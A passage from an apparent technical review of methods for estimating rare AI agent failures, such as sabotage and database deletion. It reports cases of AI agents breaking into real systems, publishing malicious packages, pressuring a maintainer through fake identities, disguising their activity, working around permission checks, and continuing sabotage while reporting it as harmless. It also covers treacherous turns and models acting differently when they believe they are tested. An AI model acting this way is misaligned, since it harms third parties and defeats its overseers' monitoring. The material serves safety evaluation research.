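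The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore risks a very large error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which saves computing time because a model can calculate it without writing any answers. This misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the elicitation probabilities with importance sampling instead.

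The line's forecasts fail when a large deployment includes a kind of query that the test did not. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it, so the ten highest scores almost certainly come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for 100,000 queries remains 1 in 60. But among 100,000 real queries, there is a 63% chance that at least one uses the trick. The test scores could fit the line perfectly without revealing this risk.

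Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail after release if attackers change their methods or users find new applications. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between the number of queries in a typical evaluation and the number in a day of real traffic.

### Extrapolating from a weakened model

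A developer may have a less safe version of the same model, in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the two versions and follow the failure rate as the blend becomes safer. At each token they combine the models' *logits*, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

blended logit = α × (safe model's logit) + (1 − α) × (unsafe model's logit)

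At α = 0 the blend is the unsafe model, and at α = 1 it is the safe one. The method searches for the blend that fails about half the time, then samples safer and safer blends until one shows no failures. It plots the logarithm of the failure rate against α, fits a straight line to the points with failure rates below 50%, and extends the line to α = 1.

For example, if the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches 1 in 100,000 at α = 1. Small errors in the measured rates can change this forecast greatly. If the second rate were 2%, a difference of one failure in 100 runs, the forecast would be 16 times higher. An actual fit uses more points, since α changes in steps of 0.05, but the safest blends still produce very few failures. The stopping rule may also bias their measured rates upwards. With 100 runs, a blend whose true rate is 0.5% enters the fit only if it fails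 at least once, and then its measured rate is at least 1%.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Qwen 3 4B together with a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They chose harmful requests that the original model refused 100 times in a row, and tried to identify which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method sorted the requests as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its probabilities are accurate, because a method could rank every request correctly while making every probability ten times too low.

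It also sorted the requests better than importance sampling did. But the importance sampling in this comparison drew answers directly from the unsafe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

The main assumption is that the line stays straight all the way to the safe model. Pernice and Aranguri observed this pattern in their data, but they have no theory that explains it, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The estimate could be wrong if the two models fail in different ways. A commenter on the post gives the example of a safe model that calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million runs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The unsafe model says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. The blends show only "numbskull" becoming rarer, so the line gives an estimate of 1 in a million, but the safe model's true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

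Importance sampling would also usually miss the second insult, but with enough samples it would eventually find it and correct the estimate. More runs would not correct an extrapolation, because they would only fit the same wrong line more precisely.

### How the methods compare

The last row gives Weighted Ensemble, the version of splitting that Liu and colleagues tested on half-written answers.

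| Method | Access needed | Rarest event checked | Examples of the failure needed? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Angell and colleagues | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Failures the steered model rarely produces |
| Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues | Model weights | About 1 in a billion (single tokens) | No, but a surrogate | Failures the surrogate neglects |
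| Worst-query forecasts, Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | The worst of 90,000 queries | A sample harmful answer, for the fast version | New kinds of query |
| Blended models, Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of both models | About 1 in 100,000 (ranking only) | No, but a less safe model | A trend that bends, or failures the unsafe model lacks |
| Weighted Ensemble | Answers that testers can restart, and model internals for the best version | About 1 in 100,000 | No, but a way to group partial answers | Groups that mix promising and hopeless answers |

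Intermediate levels don't seem necessary for short outputs. Iterative Unalignment gave useful estimates for events far rarer than any researchers have used to check splitting on half-written answers. However, its events were simpler and its signal was better.

Importance sampling is harder on long runs. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by just 0.1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 22,000. Angell and colleagues limit this by switching back to the original model, but that works only if the early tokens decide whether the run fails. An agent that deletes a database may not make the decisive choice until hours into its task.

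Splitting avoids the problem because every output comes from the unaltered model. Extrapolation from blended models also avoids it, because this method needs only the failure rate of each blend. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to whole multi-turn tests but haven't tried it. Xun and colleagues argue that most real failures offer no intermediate signal, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. That is a problem for splitting and also for Iterative Unalignment, whose surrogate has to detect progress towards a failure before any failure has occurred.

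## Can the steps of a sabotage attempt serve as levels?

Sabotage means that an agent deliberately damages work or systems entrusted to it. It usually takes several steps, such as gaining access, making a harmful change and getting that change past a reviewer. These steps could serve as levels, and an attempt that stopped partway could count as a near miss. Since 2024, evaluators have multiplied together the success rates of such steps, but mainly to find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task when told to. Estimating the risk of sabotage also requires knowing whether the agent would attempt it without being told to.

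### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the *milestone method* in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Testers divide a task into ordered steps, called milestones, and start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones. They measure how often it completes each step, then multiply the success rates. Each milestone is therefore a level, and each success rate estimates a transition probability.

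Multilevel splitting starts new runs from states that earlier runs reached. Phuong and colleagues instead started the agent from a "golden" solution to the earlier steps, written by a person. This lets testers measure agents on the fourth step even if no agent has ever completed the first. But an agent may do better or worse when continuing from a person's solution than from its own.

One of their tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues gave each success probability a uniform prior, the same one used above for near misses without an accident. After ten failures, each probability's posterior mean is 1/12, and the product of the four means is about 1 in 21,000.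 Their upper limit for the product, which it has a 2.5% posterior probability of exceeding, was below 1 in 2,700.

Forty complete runs without a success would have given an upper limit of 8.6% with a uniform prior. The limit from the milestones is more than 200 times lower because it comes from multiplying four small numbers. Multiplying them makes sense only if the agent has to pass all four milestones to succeed.

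### Checking the method against measured success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that agents complete often enough for successes to be counted directly. The tasks had two to eight steps and included debugging a program, following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders, and calculating quantities of a refrigerant. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5. For each task, the researchers collected 100 complete runs and another 100 runs for each milestone. They started each run for a later milestone from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous one, which makes this multilevel splitting with fixed levels.

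The agents had to submit an answer at every milestone. Under strict grading, a complete run succeeded only if all its answers were correct and in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Measured, strict grading | Measured, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
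| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Trail of puzzles | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Refrigerant volumes | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate fell within the estimate's confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, it fell outside the interval for seven, and the estimate was too low for all ten. Two of those seven misses were smaller than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. Among the larger misses, the estimate was half the measured rate for the trail of puzzles and a thirtieth of it for the script task, although the script task's measured rate of 3% rests on only three successes.

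The estimates were too low because some runs bypassed a milestone, giving a wrong intermediate answer or none, and still got the final answer right. Outcome grading counted these runs as successes, but the milestone estimate excluded them. In one task, the researchers expected agents to work out a speed in kilometres per hour, and one agent used marathons per hour instead. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with more complex tasks. For example, a programmer can fix the bugs in a large codebase in many different orders, and any fixed sequence of milestones would exclude most of them. For dangerous tasks, an estimate that is too low understates the risk. Counting every run that produces the target event, as described earlier, would also solve the problem here.

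The single miss under strict grading had a different cause. In the script task, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and all 100 runs at the second milestone started from copies of those seven solutions. This gave an estimate of 0.1%, below the measured 1%. When the researchers started the runs from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, well above the measured rate.

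Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback for milestones that an agent never passes. The agent writes several candidate messages, testers sort them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th candidate multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate halves at each step even if the expert always picks the first candidate. For the eight-step doubling task, this method gave 0.4% (one half to the eighth power), although the agent succeeded in 96% of complete runs. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were too low for all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates.

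All these tasks had success rates of 1% or more, so the test can't show whether the errors would be similar for much rarer events. It does support multiplying success rates when the agent must pass every milestone to succeed.

### What a failed attempt erases

The limit of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete trial, but an agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. They show that the rate depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

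Suppose there are k steps, each with success probability p, and the agent makes B attempts. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can start at B − k + 1 different attempts, and each possible streak has probability p^k. Adding these up gives an upper limit:

P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p^k, or roughly B × p^k

If the agent keeps every step it has completed, its k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, so

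P(completion) ≈ (B × p)^k / k!

Both approximations hold when there are many attempts and the resulting risk is small. With four steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the risk over 100 attempts is about 1 in 10 billion when a failure erases all progress and about 4 in a million when progress is kept. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk and multiplies the second by about 16.

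The researchers then applied this to the record of ten failures at each of four steps, the kind of record they call a *clean sheet*. They asked how many attempts could be made, given that record, before the risk of completion could exceed 1%.

1. They rule out success probabilities that would make forty failures too surprising, with a chance below 2.5%. If all four steps have the same probability p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which equals 2.5% at p = 0.0881.
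2. At that value, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.0881^4, or about 6 in 100,000.
3. If failures erase everything, the risk over B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.0000602. This stays below 1% up to B = 169.
4. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk is the chance of at least four successes in B attempts. This is 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven, so the limit is 10.

Unequal success probabilities barely change either limit. A computer search over the possible combinations raised the limit of 169 to 185. The same forty failures can therefore support a claim about 185 attempts or about 10, depending on a fact about the agent's surroundings that the tests did not measure.

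More testing helps far less if the agent keeps its progress, as the researchers' other calculations show:

| Steps | Failures observed per step | Attempts allowed if failures erase everything | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

For a million attempts and a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 1,200 failures across the four steps if a failure erases all progress, or about 16 million if progress is kept.

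Many real tasks lie in between, because the agent can save its progress at some points and not at others. Suppose it must complete three steps in one session, but can then retry the fourth without limit. With enough attempts, the fourth step is almost certain to succeed, so testing it barely improves the estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in the limit of rare events, the best plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the first three steps.

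These guarantees hold only if no attempt can bypass a step, no common cause makes the steps succeed together, and the success probabilities from the prepared states are at least as high as those in real use (the transport assumption). The next section examines these conditions.

### Agents that keep their progress

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that testers should assume an agent keeps its progress unless they have made sure it doesn't. Neither was strictly sabotage, because the agents were pursuing tasks that testers had given them, but both involved harmful attempts with several steps.

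Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the internet open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, decided within its first 70 actions to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. It published the package more than 1,300 actions later, after mostly unsuccessful attempts to register the account it needed. Each failure used up a few actions, but the model kept the access and information it had already gained.

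Progress can also pass from one run to another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts, so a formula that treats the 122 runs as separate attempts, each starting from nothing, would be wrong here.

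### Could it, and would it?

In a milestone test, the agent has instructions to complete the step. In real use, it must also be inclined to take it:

P(next step) = P(agent tries) × P(agent succeeds | it tries)

The milestone method measures the second factor, *ability*, and in effect assumes the first, *inclination*, is 1. If the agent makes a genuine effort in the tests, the product of its success rates is an upper limit on the risk along that sequence of steps. For a weak agent such as Gemini 1.0, this limit can be low enough to be reassuring. For an agent that succeeds at each of four steps 90% of the time, the limit is 66%, and any reassurance has to come from evidence that the agent is unlikely to attempt sabotage.

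Testers can measure a model's willingness to attack separately from its ability by making every step easy. Anthropic did this in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the company Hugging Face. None of the eight production models in the test attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

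Testers need to measure an agent's inclination to take the later steps of sabotage in the middle of an attempt, because an agent that has begun may be much more willing to continue. Suppose an agent begins sabotage in 1 run in 10,000 and, once it has begun, is willing to take each of three further steps with a probability of 0.9. It is then willing to take all four steps in about 7 runs in 100,000. If testers instead measured each step from a fresh start, as they might with abilities, and found a rate of 1 in 10,000 for each, multiplying the four rates would give 1 in 10 quadrillion.

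In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues at AISI placed four Claude models in simulated jobs as research agents inside an AI company, using a suite of 297 scenarios. One test measured whether the models sabotaged the research when given opportunities to do so. In the other, a *continuation test*, the models continued transcripts of the reasoning and actions of an agent that had already started to sabotage the work. A separate model had written these transcripts, and the researchers cut them off at various points.

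No model began sabotage by itself. In the continuation test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A score based only on what the agent reports to its user would not capture much of its progress through the sabotage.

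If the researchers ran each of the 297 scenarios once, the chance that Mythos Preview starts sabotage is below about 1% by the 3/n rule. Multiplying that by the 7% rate of continuing from the other test would give a rough upper limit of 7 in 10,000 on the chance that it does both. But a model that has started sabotage for its own reasons may be much more willing to continue than one that is given another model's attempt.

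The model may also detect that it did not write the earlier steps. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can detect inserted or edited text in their own past output more often than chance. Some models disavow the inserted steps or resist continuing them, which would make the measured inclination too low. A low continuation rate therefore does not set an upper limit on the chance that a model would continue its own sabotage.

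### Why the attempt ended

An aborted attempt appears in a log as a run that reached one level but not the next. The run can end because the agent chose to stop, because it lacked the ability to continue, because it met an obstacle, or because a person intervened. These causes have different implications for the probability of moving from that level to the next.

**The agent chose to stop.** This is the most direct evidence of low inclination, but a single stop may be luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model had broken into other companies' systems when it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, letting it take up to ten further actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. An analyst who read only the original log might have concluded that the model reliably avoids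 real targets.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would continue past 100 actions 57% of the time and past 500 actions 6% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The choice also depended on details that a simple list of steps would leave out. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the latest message reminded it which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

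An agent also needs a way to stop, so one that keeps going may be less inclined to do so than it appears from its log. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and in between it broke into systems belonging to other people. The internal research model had also lost its target. When its instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, it abandoned the task within four turns in every rerun.

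**The agent tried and failed.** The agent was clearly inclined to act in that run, so the next transition depends on its ability and the number of tries. A step that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. An agent that fails one way may also look for another, as Mythos 5 did when it couldn't register an account with its first choices of email provider. Ability is the factor most likely to rise with the next model, so a record of failed tries is weak evidence of how a more capable successor with the same inclinations would do.

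**An obstacle stopped it.** A permission check, a broken connection or a time limit can end a run that would otherwise have continued. If a check blocks an action, the agent had already tried to take it, so the log shows inclination but not whether the action would have worked. Anthropic did a limited number of reruns from points where the automatic permission check in its coding tool would have blocked an action. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions to get around the block. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company but kept exploring. The internal research model rarely tried to continue the attack, but the check would have blocked only 7% of its actions.

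A run that ends at a time limit provides less information. The Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was preparing a second malicious package. An analyst who counts this as a failure to reach the next level will underestimate the transition probability, because the run ended before the model could succeed or fail. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, meaning that the step had not happened by the time the record ended.

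In the most serious case in AISI's tests, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent had completed every earlier step its plan required, so the remaining factor was the chance that a reviewer would approve the code. If reviewers approve such a change 1 time in 50, an agent that submits it to 40 projects has a 55% chance of getting it into at least one. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

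The refusal ended the attempt but may not have changed the agent's inclination. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity to continue.

### Separating the endings in an estimate

An analyst who treats all aborted attempts alike can be badly wrong about what would happen under other conditions. Suppose that 100 logged runs reached the same step of a sabotage attempt, with these invented results:

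| What happened next | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the step | 10 |
| The agent chose to stop | 60 |
| The agent tried and failed | 10 |
| The agent tried, and a permission check blocked it | 15 |
| A person ended the run before the agent had chosen | 5 |

The simple transition probability is 10%. The agent made a choice in 95 runs and tried to take the step in 35 of them, so its inclination was 37%. The permission check let 20 of these tries through, and 10 succeeded, so its ability was 50%. If the blocked tries would have succeeded just as often, the transition probability without the permission check would be 37% × 50%, or about 18%.

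This calculation leaves out the five runs that a person ended, on the assumption that they were typical. They probably weren't, because people tend to intervene when a run looks dangerous. The agent's inclination was 40% if it would have tried in all five, and 35% if it would have tried in none. The range is narrow because people ended so few runs. If they had ended 50 of the 100, and the agent had tried in 18 of the other 50, its inclination could be anywhere from 18% to 68%.

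## When does a precursor mislead?

Analysts who count credential searches to estimate how often agents delete databases need the two to be related in a particular way. For any precursor B, the probability of the target event has two parts:

P(target) = P(B) × P(target | B) + P(no B) × P(target | no B)

An estimate based on B includes only the first part. The analyst has usually seen too few target events to measure P(target | B), so they borrow its value from elsewhere, such as a test or an older model. The *precursor assumption* is that target events without B are rare enough to ignore, and that the borrowed value is correct for the runs the analyst applies it to. With several levels, both conditions must hold at every level.

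A behaviour counts as a precursor if it makes the target event more likely than usual, but an estimate based on that behaviour will be too low if most target events happen without it. Suppose an agent searches for credentials in 1 run in 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 of the runs with a search ends in a deletion, while the deletion rate over all runs is 1 in a million. A search makes a deletion ten times as likely as usual, so it qualifies as a precursor. But only 1% of deletions follow a search, so an estimate based on searches would be 100 times too low.

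### Routes that skip the levels

When some runs can bypass the levels, the total is

P(target) = P(target via the levels) + P(target by another route)

If the probabilities of the levels multiply to 1 in 10 million and a direct route that skips them has a probability of 1 in a million, the total is 11 in 10 million, which is eleven times the estimate from the levels alone. That estimate could also misdirect safety work, since halving the risk on the measured route would lower the total by less than 5%.

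Agents often bypass milestones even where testers try to avoid it. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the milestone method, but agents still skipped enough milestones to make the estimates too low.

In a simulation, testers can fix this by counting every run that produces the target event, but most repetitions may still miss the second route. Bréhier and colleagues traced this problem to the number of routes. They simulated a particle crossing between two valleys in two landscapes, one with a single path and one with two paths, where the probability of crossing was about the same. Every score they tried gave similar precision when there was one path, but when there were two, a score based only on horizontal position gave much more erratic estimates than the others. They advise choosing a score that keeps the mix of routes roughly constant from level to level.

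Closeness to the target event can be a poor score for a near miss, even though it is the most obvious one. Bréhier and colleagues also tried scoring by closeness to the destination in the problem with an upper and a lower route described earlier. Leaving out the 1,000 largest of six million estimates reduced the average by a factor of 14, so almost all of the average came from those few repetitions.

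A better remedy is to define levels by what the target event requires. An agent can find a powerful token in many ways, or have one from the start, but it can't delete anything through the provider until the provider receives an authorised delete request. Yang and colleagues use a similar idea when they reward the delete command because it is a necessary condition for the failure. An agent can't bypass a necessary condition, but there may be few such conditions, which leaves large gaps between levels and makes the estimate less precise. Developers can sometimes add one, for example by having the provider accept a deletion only with a code from a separate approval service. Every route to deletion then has to go through that service or break it.

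Without such a condition, testers can put an upper limit on the probability of the other routes only by running the whole task. After 10,000 complete runs without a target event, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the probability of a bypass, which is 3,000 times the estimate of 1 in 10 million from the levels. The levels may still give the best estimate, but they barely lower the upper limit that testers can guarantee.

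### Hidden conditions that link the steps

Suppose two steps both succeed when a hidden condition is present, such as a secret goal or a leaked administrator password, and both fail otherwise. If the condition is present in 1% of runs, testers who start fresh runs for each step will measure a 1% success rate for both. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% probability that both steps succeed in the same run, but the true probability is 1%, because the second step succeeds whenever the first one does.

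Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a version of this example to explain a condition in their guarantees for repeated attempts. The success rate measured in tests must be an upper limit on the chance of success after every possible history, not just on average, and a history includes anything the agent remembers and any hidden state it carries. In the example, the second step succeeds 1% of the time on average over fresh starts, but 100% of the time after a success at the first step, which is the only history from which a run can complete both steps.

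A hidden condition can account for most of the risk even if it is too rare to noticeably change the measured rates. Suppose each step normally succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, but a condition present in 1 run in 10,000 makes every step succeed. Testers would measure a success rate of 1.01% at each step instead of 1%.

| Steps | Product of the measured rates | True probability |
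|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding steps makes the product look safer and safer, while the true probability settles at the frequency of the hidden condition.

Testing the steps separately loses its advantage if testers can't rule out any form of dependence between them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) on systems that fail only when all their components fail. If the components may fail together in any way, testing them separately gives no better limit than testing the whole system. For example, the record discussed above has ten failures at each of four milestones. If the steps are independent, this record limits the success probability of one complete trial to about 6 in 100,000. If one hidden condition could make all four steps succeed, each of the forty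 tests is only another chance to meet that condition, and the limit rises to 8.8%.

Testers can avoid this error by measuring each step on runs that completed the earlier steps without help. In the two-step example, the second step always succeeds on those runs, so multiplying 1% by 100% gives the right answer. Splitting does this automatically, as long as the saved state includes the hidden condition. It can still miss a rare condition, just as it can miss a rare bypass.

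Testers who have measured each step only separately can check with little extra testing whether the steps are independent. They let the agent attempt both steps in the same run, then compare the number of joint successes with the number expected from multiplying the separate success rates. In the two-step example, 300 runs would give about three joint successes, compared with 0.03 if the steps were independent. Testers should also spread the runs over different days, tasks and software versions. A faulty update at the cloud provider could make many runs fail together, and tests that all take place on one afternoon will either all include it or all miss it.

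### Careless near misses and deliberate catastrophes

Near misses and catastrophes may come from different kinds of behaviour. A careless agent misreads a path or assumes that a token applies only to the test system. A scheming agent, one that covertly pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend, might wait for a good opportunity and so make few failed attempts. The table gives invented numbers per million runs.

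| | Near misses | Target events |
|---|---|---|
| Careless errors | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Deliberate action | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this example, careless errors cause a near miss in 1 run in 1,000, and each near miss has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. Deliberate attempts occur in only 1 run in 10 million, but half of them succeed. They therefore cause five-sixths of the catastrophes, even though almost all near misses come from carelessness. An analyst who estimates the risk from near misses alone will get 0.01 catastrophes per million runs, a sixth of the true rate. Halving the careless errors would halve the near misses but reduce catastrophes by only 8%.

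Heinrich's triangle fails for the same reason when it combines falls with gas leaks. But an AI agent, unlike a gas leak, might try to avoid being noticed. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that an agent has a reason to appear friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change it. Once it can resist them, that reason disappears, so its good behaviour before then is weak evidence about what it will do afterwards.

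How often near misses precede a catastrophe depends on how well an agent can judge its own chances of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the average number of failed attempts before the first success is (1 − s)/s. An agent that acts only when it has a 90% chance of success fails about once for every nine successes, so the first attempt anyone sees will probably be a catastrophe. If it believes its chance is 90% but it is really 10%, it will fail nine times on average before it succeeds. Near misses should therefore be common if agents become able to attempt catastrophic actions before they can judge whether those actions will work, and rare if they can judge this first.

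There are reasons to expect some early failures. AI systems' abilities are uneven, so an agent could plan well and still misjudge an unfamiliar security system. An agent that expects its developers to retrain it might also act early, because it could lose its present goals if it waits. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, since lies quickly become complicated to maintain. *Treacherous Turn* notes that people sometimes call such an early failure a "sordid stumble".

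Deliberate action also needs preparation and practice, which can themselves be precursors. Claude Mythos 5, for example, failed many times to register an account before it published its malicious package. Suppose an attack takes ten preparatory steps and monitors have a 20% chance of recognising each one. If these chances are independent, the monitors will notice at least one step 89% of the time. This falls to 10% if the agent can make each step look so ordinary that monitors have only a 1% chance of recognising it. Independence is doubtful here as well, because an agent that can hide one step can probably hide the others.

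Reruns can help to separate the two kinds of near miss. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias (the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal) and variance (randomness in what the model does). Failures that come mostly from variance resemble industrial accidents, and they often disappear when the model is sampled again. Suppose testers restart 100 near misses 20 times each, and 5% of the reruns end in the target event. If every near miss carried the same 5% risk, most would produce the event once or not at all. But if five of them produce it every time and the others never do, the 5% average greatly understates the risk for those five and overstates it for the rest.

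Analysts can then estimate a separate rate for each kind of behaviour and add the results, but only for kinds that have appeared at least once. In the table above, a deliberate near miss occurs once in 20 million runs, so a developer with records of a million runs would probably have no such near miss to rerun.

### Prepared states and real ones

Many of these remedies require new tests, so they depend on the transport assumption that what testers measure in prepared states carries over to real use. OpenAI researchers checked a similar assumption for ordinary misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. They used the results to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after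 release, in 20 categories such as sexual content and deceiving users about its tools.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high, so the forecast would have been badly wrong as an upper limit.

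To find the source of such errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the test environment. The test environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the production version, and they have since corrected this.

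An error of this size matters more when testers multiply several transition probabilities. If each of five probabilities is too low by a factor of 2, the product is too low by a factor of 32, and if each is too low by a factor of 5, the product is too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations because agents' tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues also worked with records of OpenAI employees using its coding agent, and had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network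 services, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. This is encouraging for replaying near misses, although an agent might notice differences that the judge did not.

Agents may also recognise that they did not write the history they are given. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a test that inserted misaligned actions into models' past output, in which Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of these histories. The test had no control group of misaligned histories that the model wrote itself, because it is difficult to get the model to produce them. On ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work, so a denial alone is weak evidence that a model has recognised a prepared history.

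Asking models whether they wrote the earlier steps can also miss part of the effect. In about a quarter of trials in simpler tests about preferences, Opus 4.5 abandoned an inserted answer without identifying it as someone else's. Testers can reduce the problem by starting from the model's own output and by removing accidental clues. In one dataset, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

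*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. This does not show that the model considers the question while working. But in the evaluations for scheming and for exploiting flaws in tasks, it reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

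Suppose a model takes a harmful step in 1 in 1,000 of the runs it believes are real and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of tests, the rate measured in testing is 1 in 100,000. If it mistakes 5% of real runs for tests, the rate in real use is 95 in 100,000, or 95 times as high. Actual models may change their behaviour less when they believe they are being tested, but testers can't correct for the effect without knowing its size.

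Using real conversations reduces evaluation awareness. In the simulated deployments, all three measures of it were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines the clues a model could use to recognise a test. It compares evaluations with records of AISI staff using Anthropic's coding agent, to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment.

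A developer can check the transport assumption before release by rerunning the current model in the test environment and comparing the results with its logs. But this works only for behaviour common enough to appear in both. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also provide little evidence of how a model will use tools introduced later.

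### When the precursor becomes rarer but the risk does not

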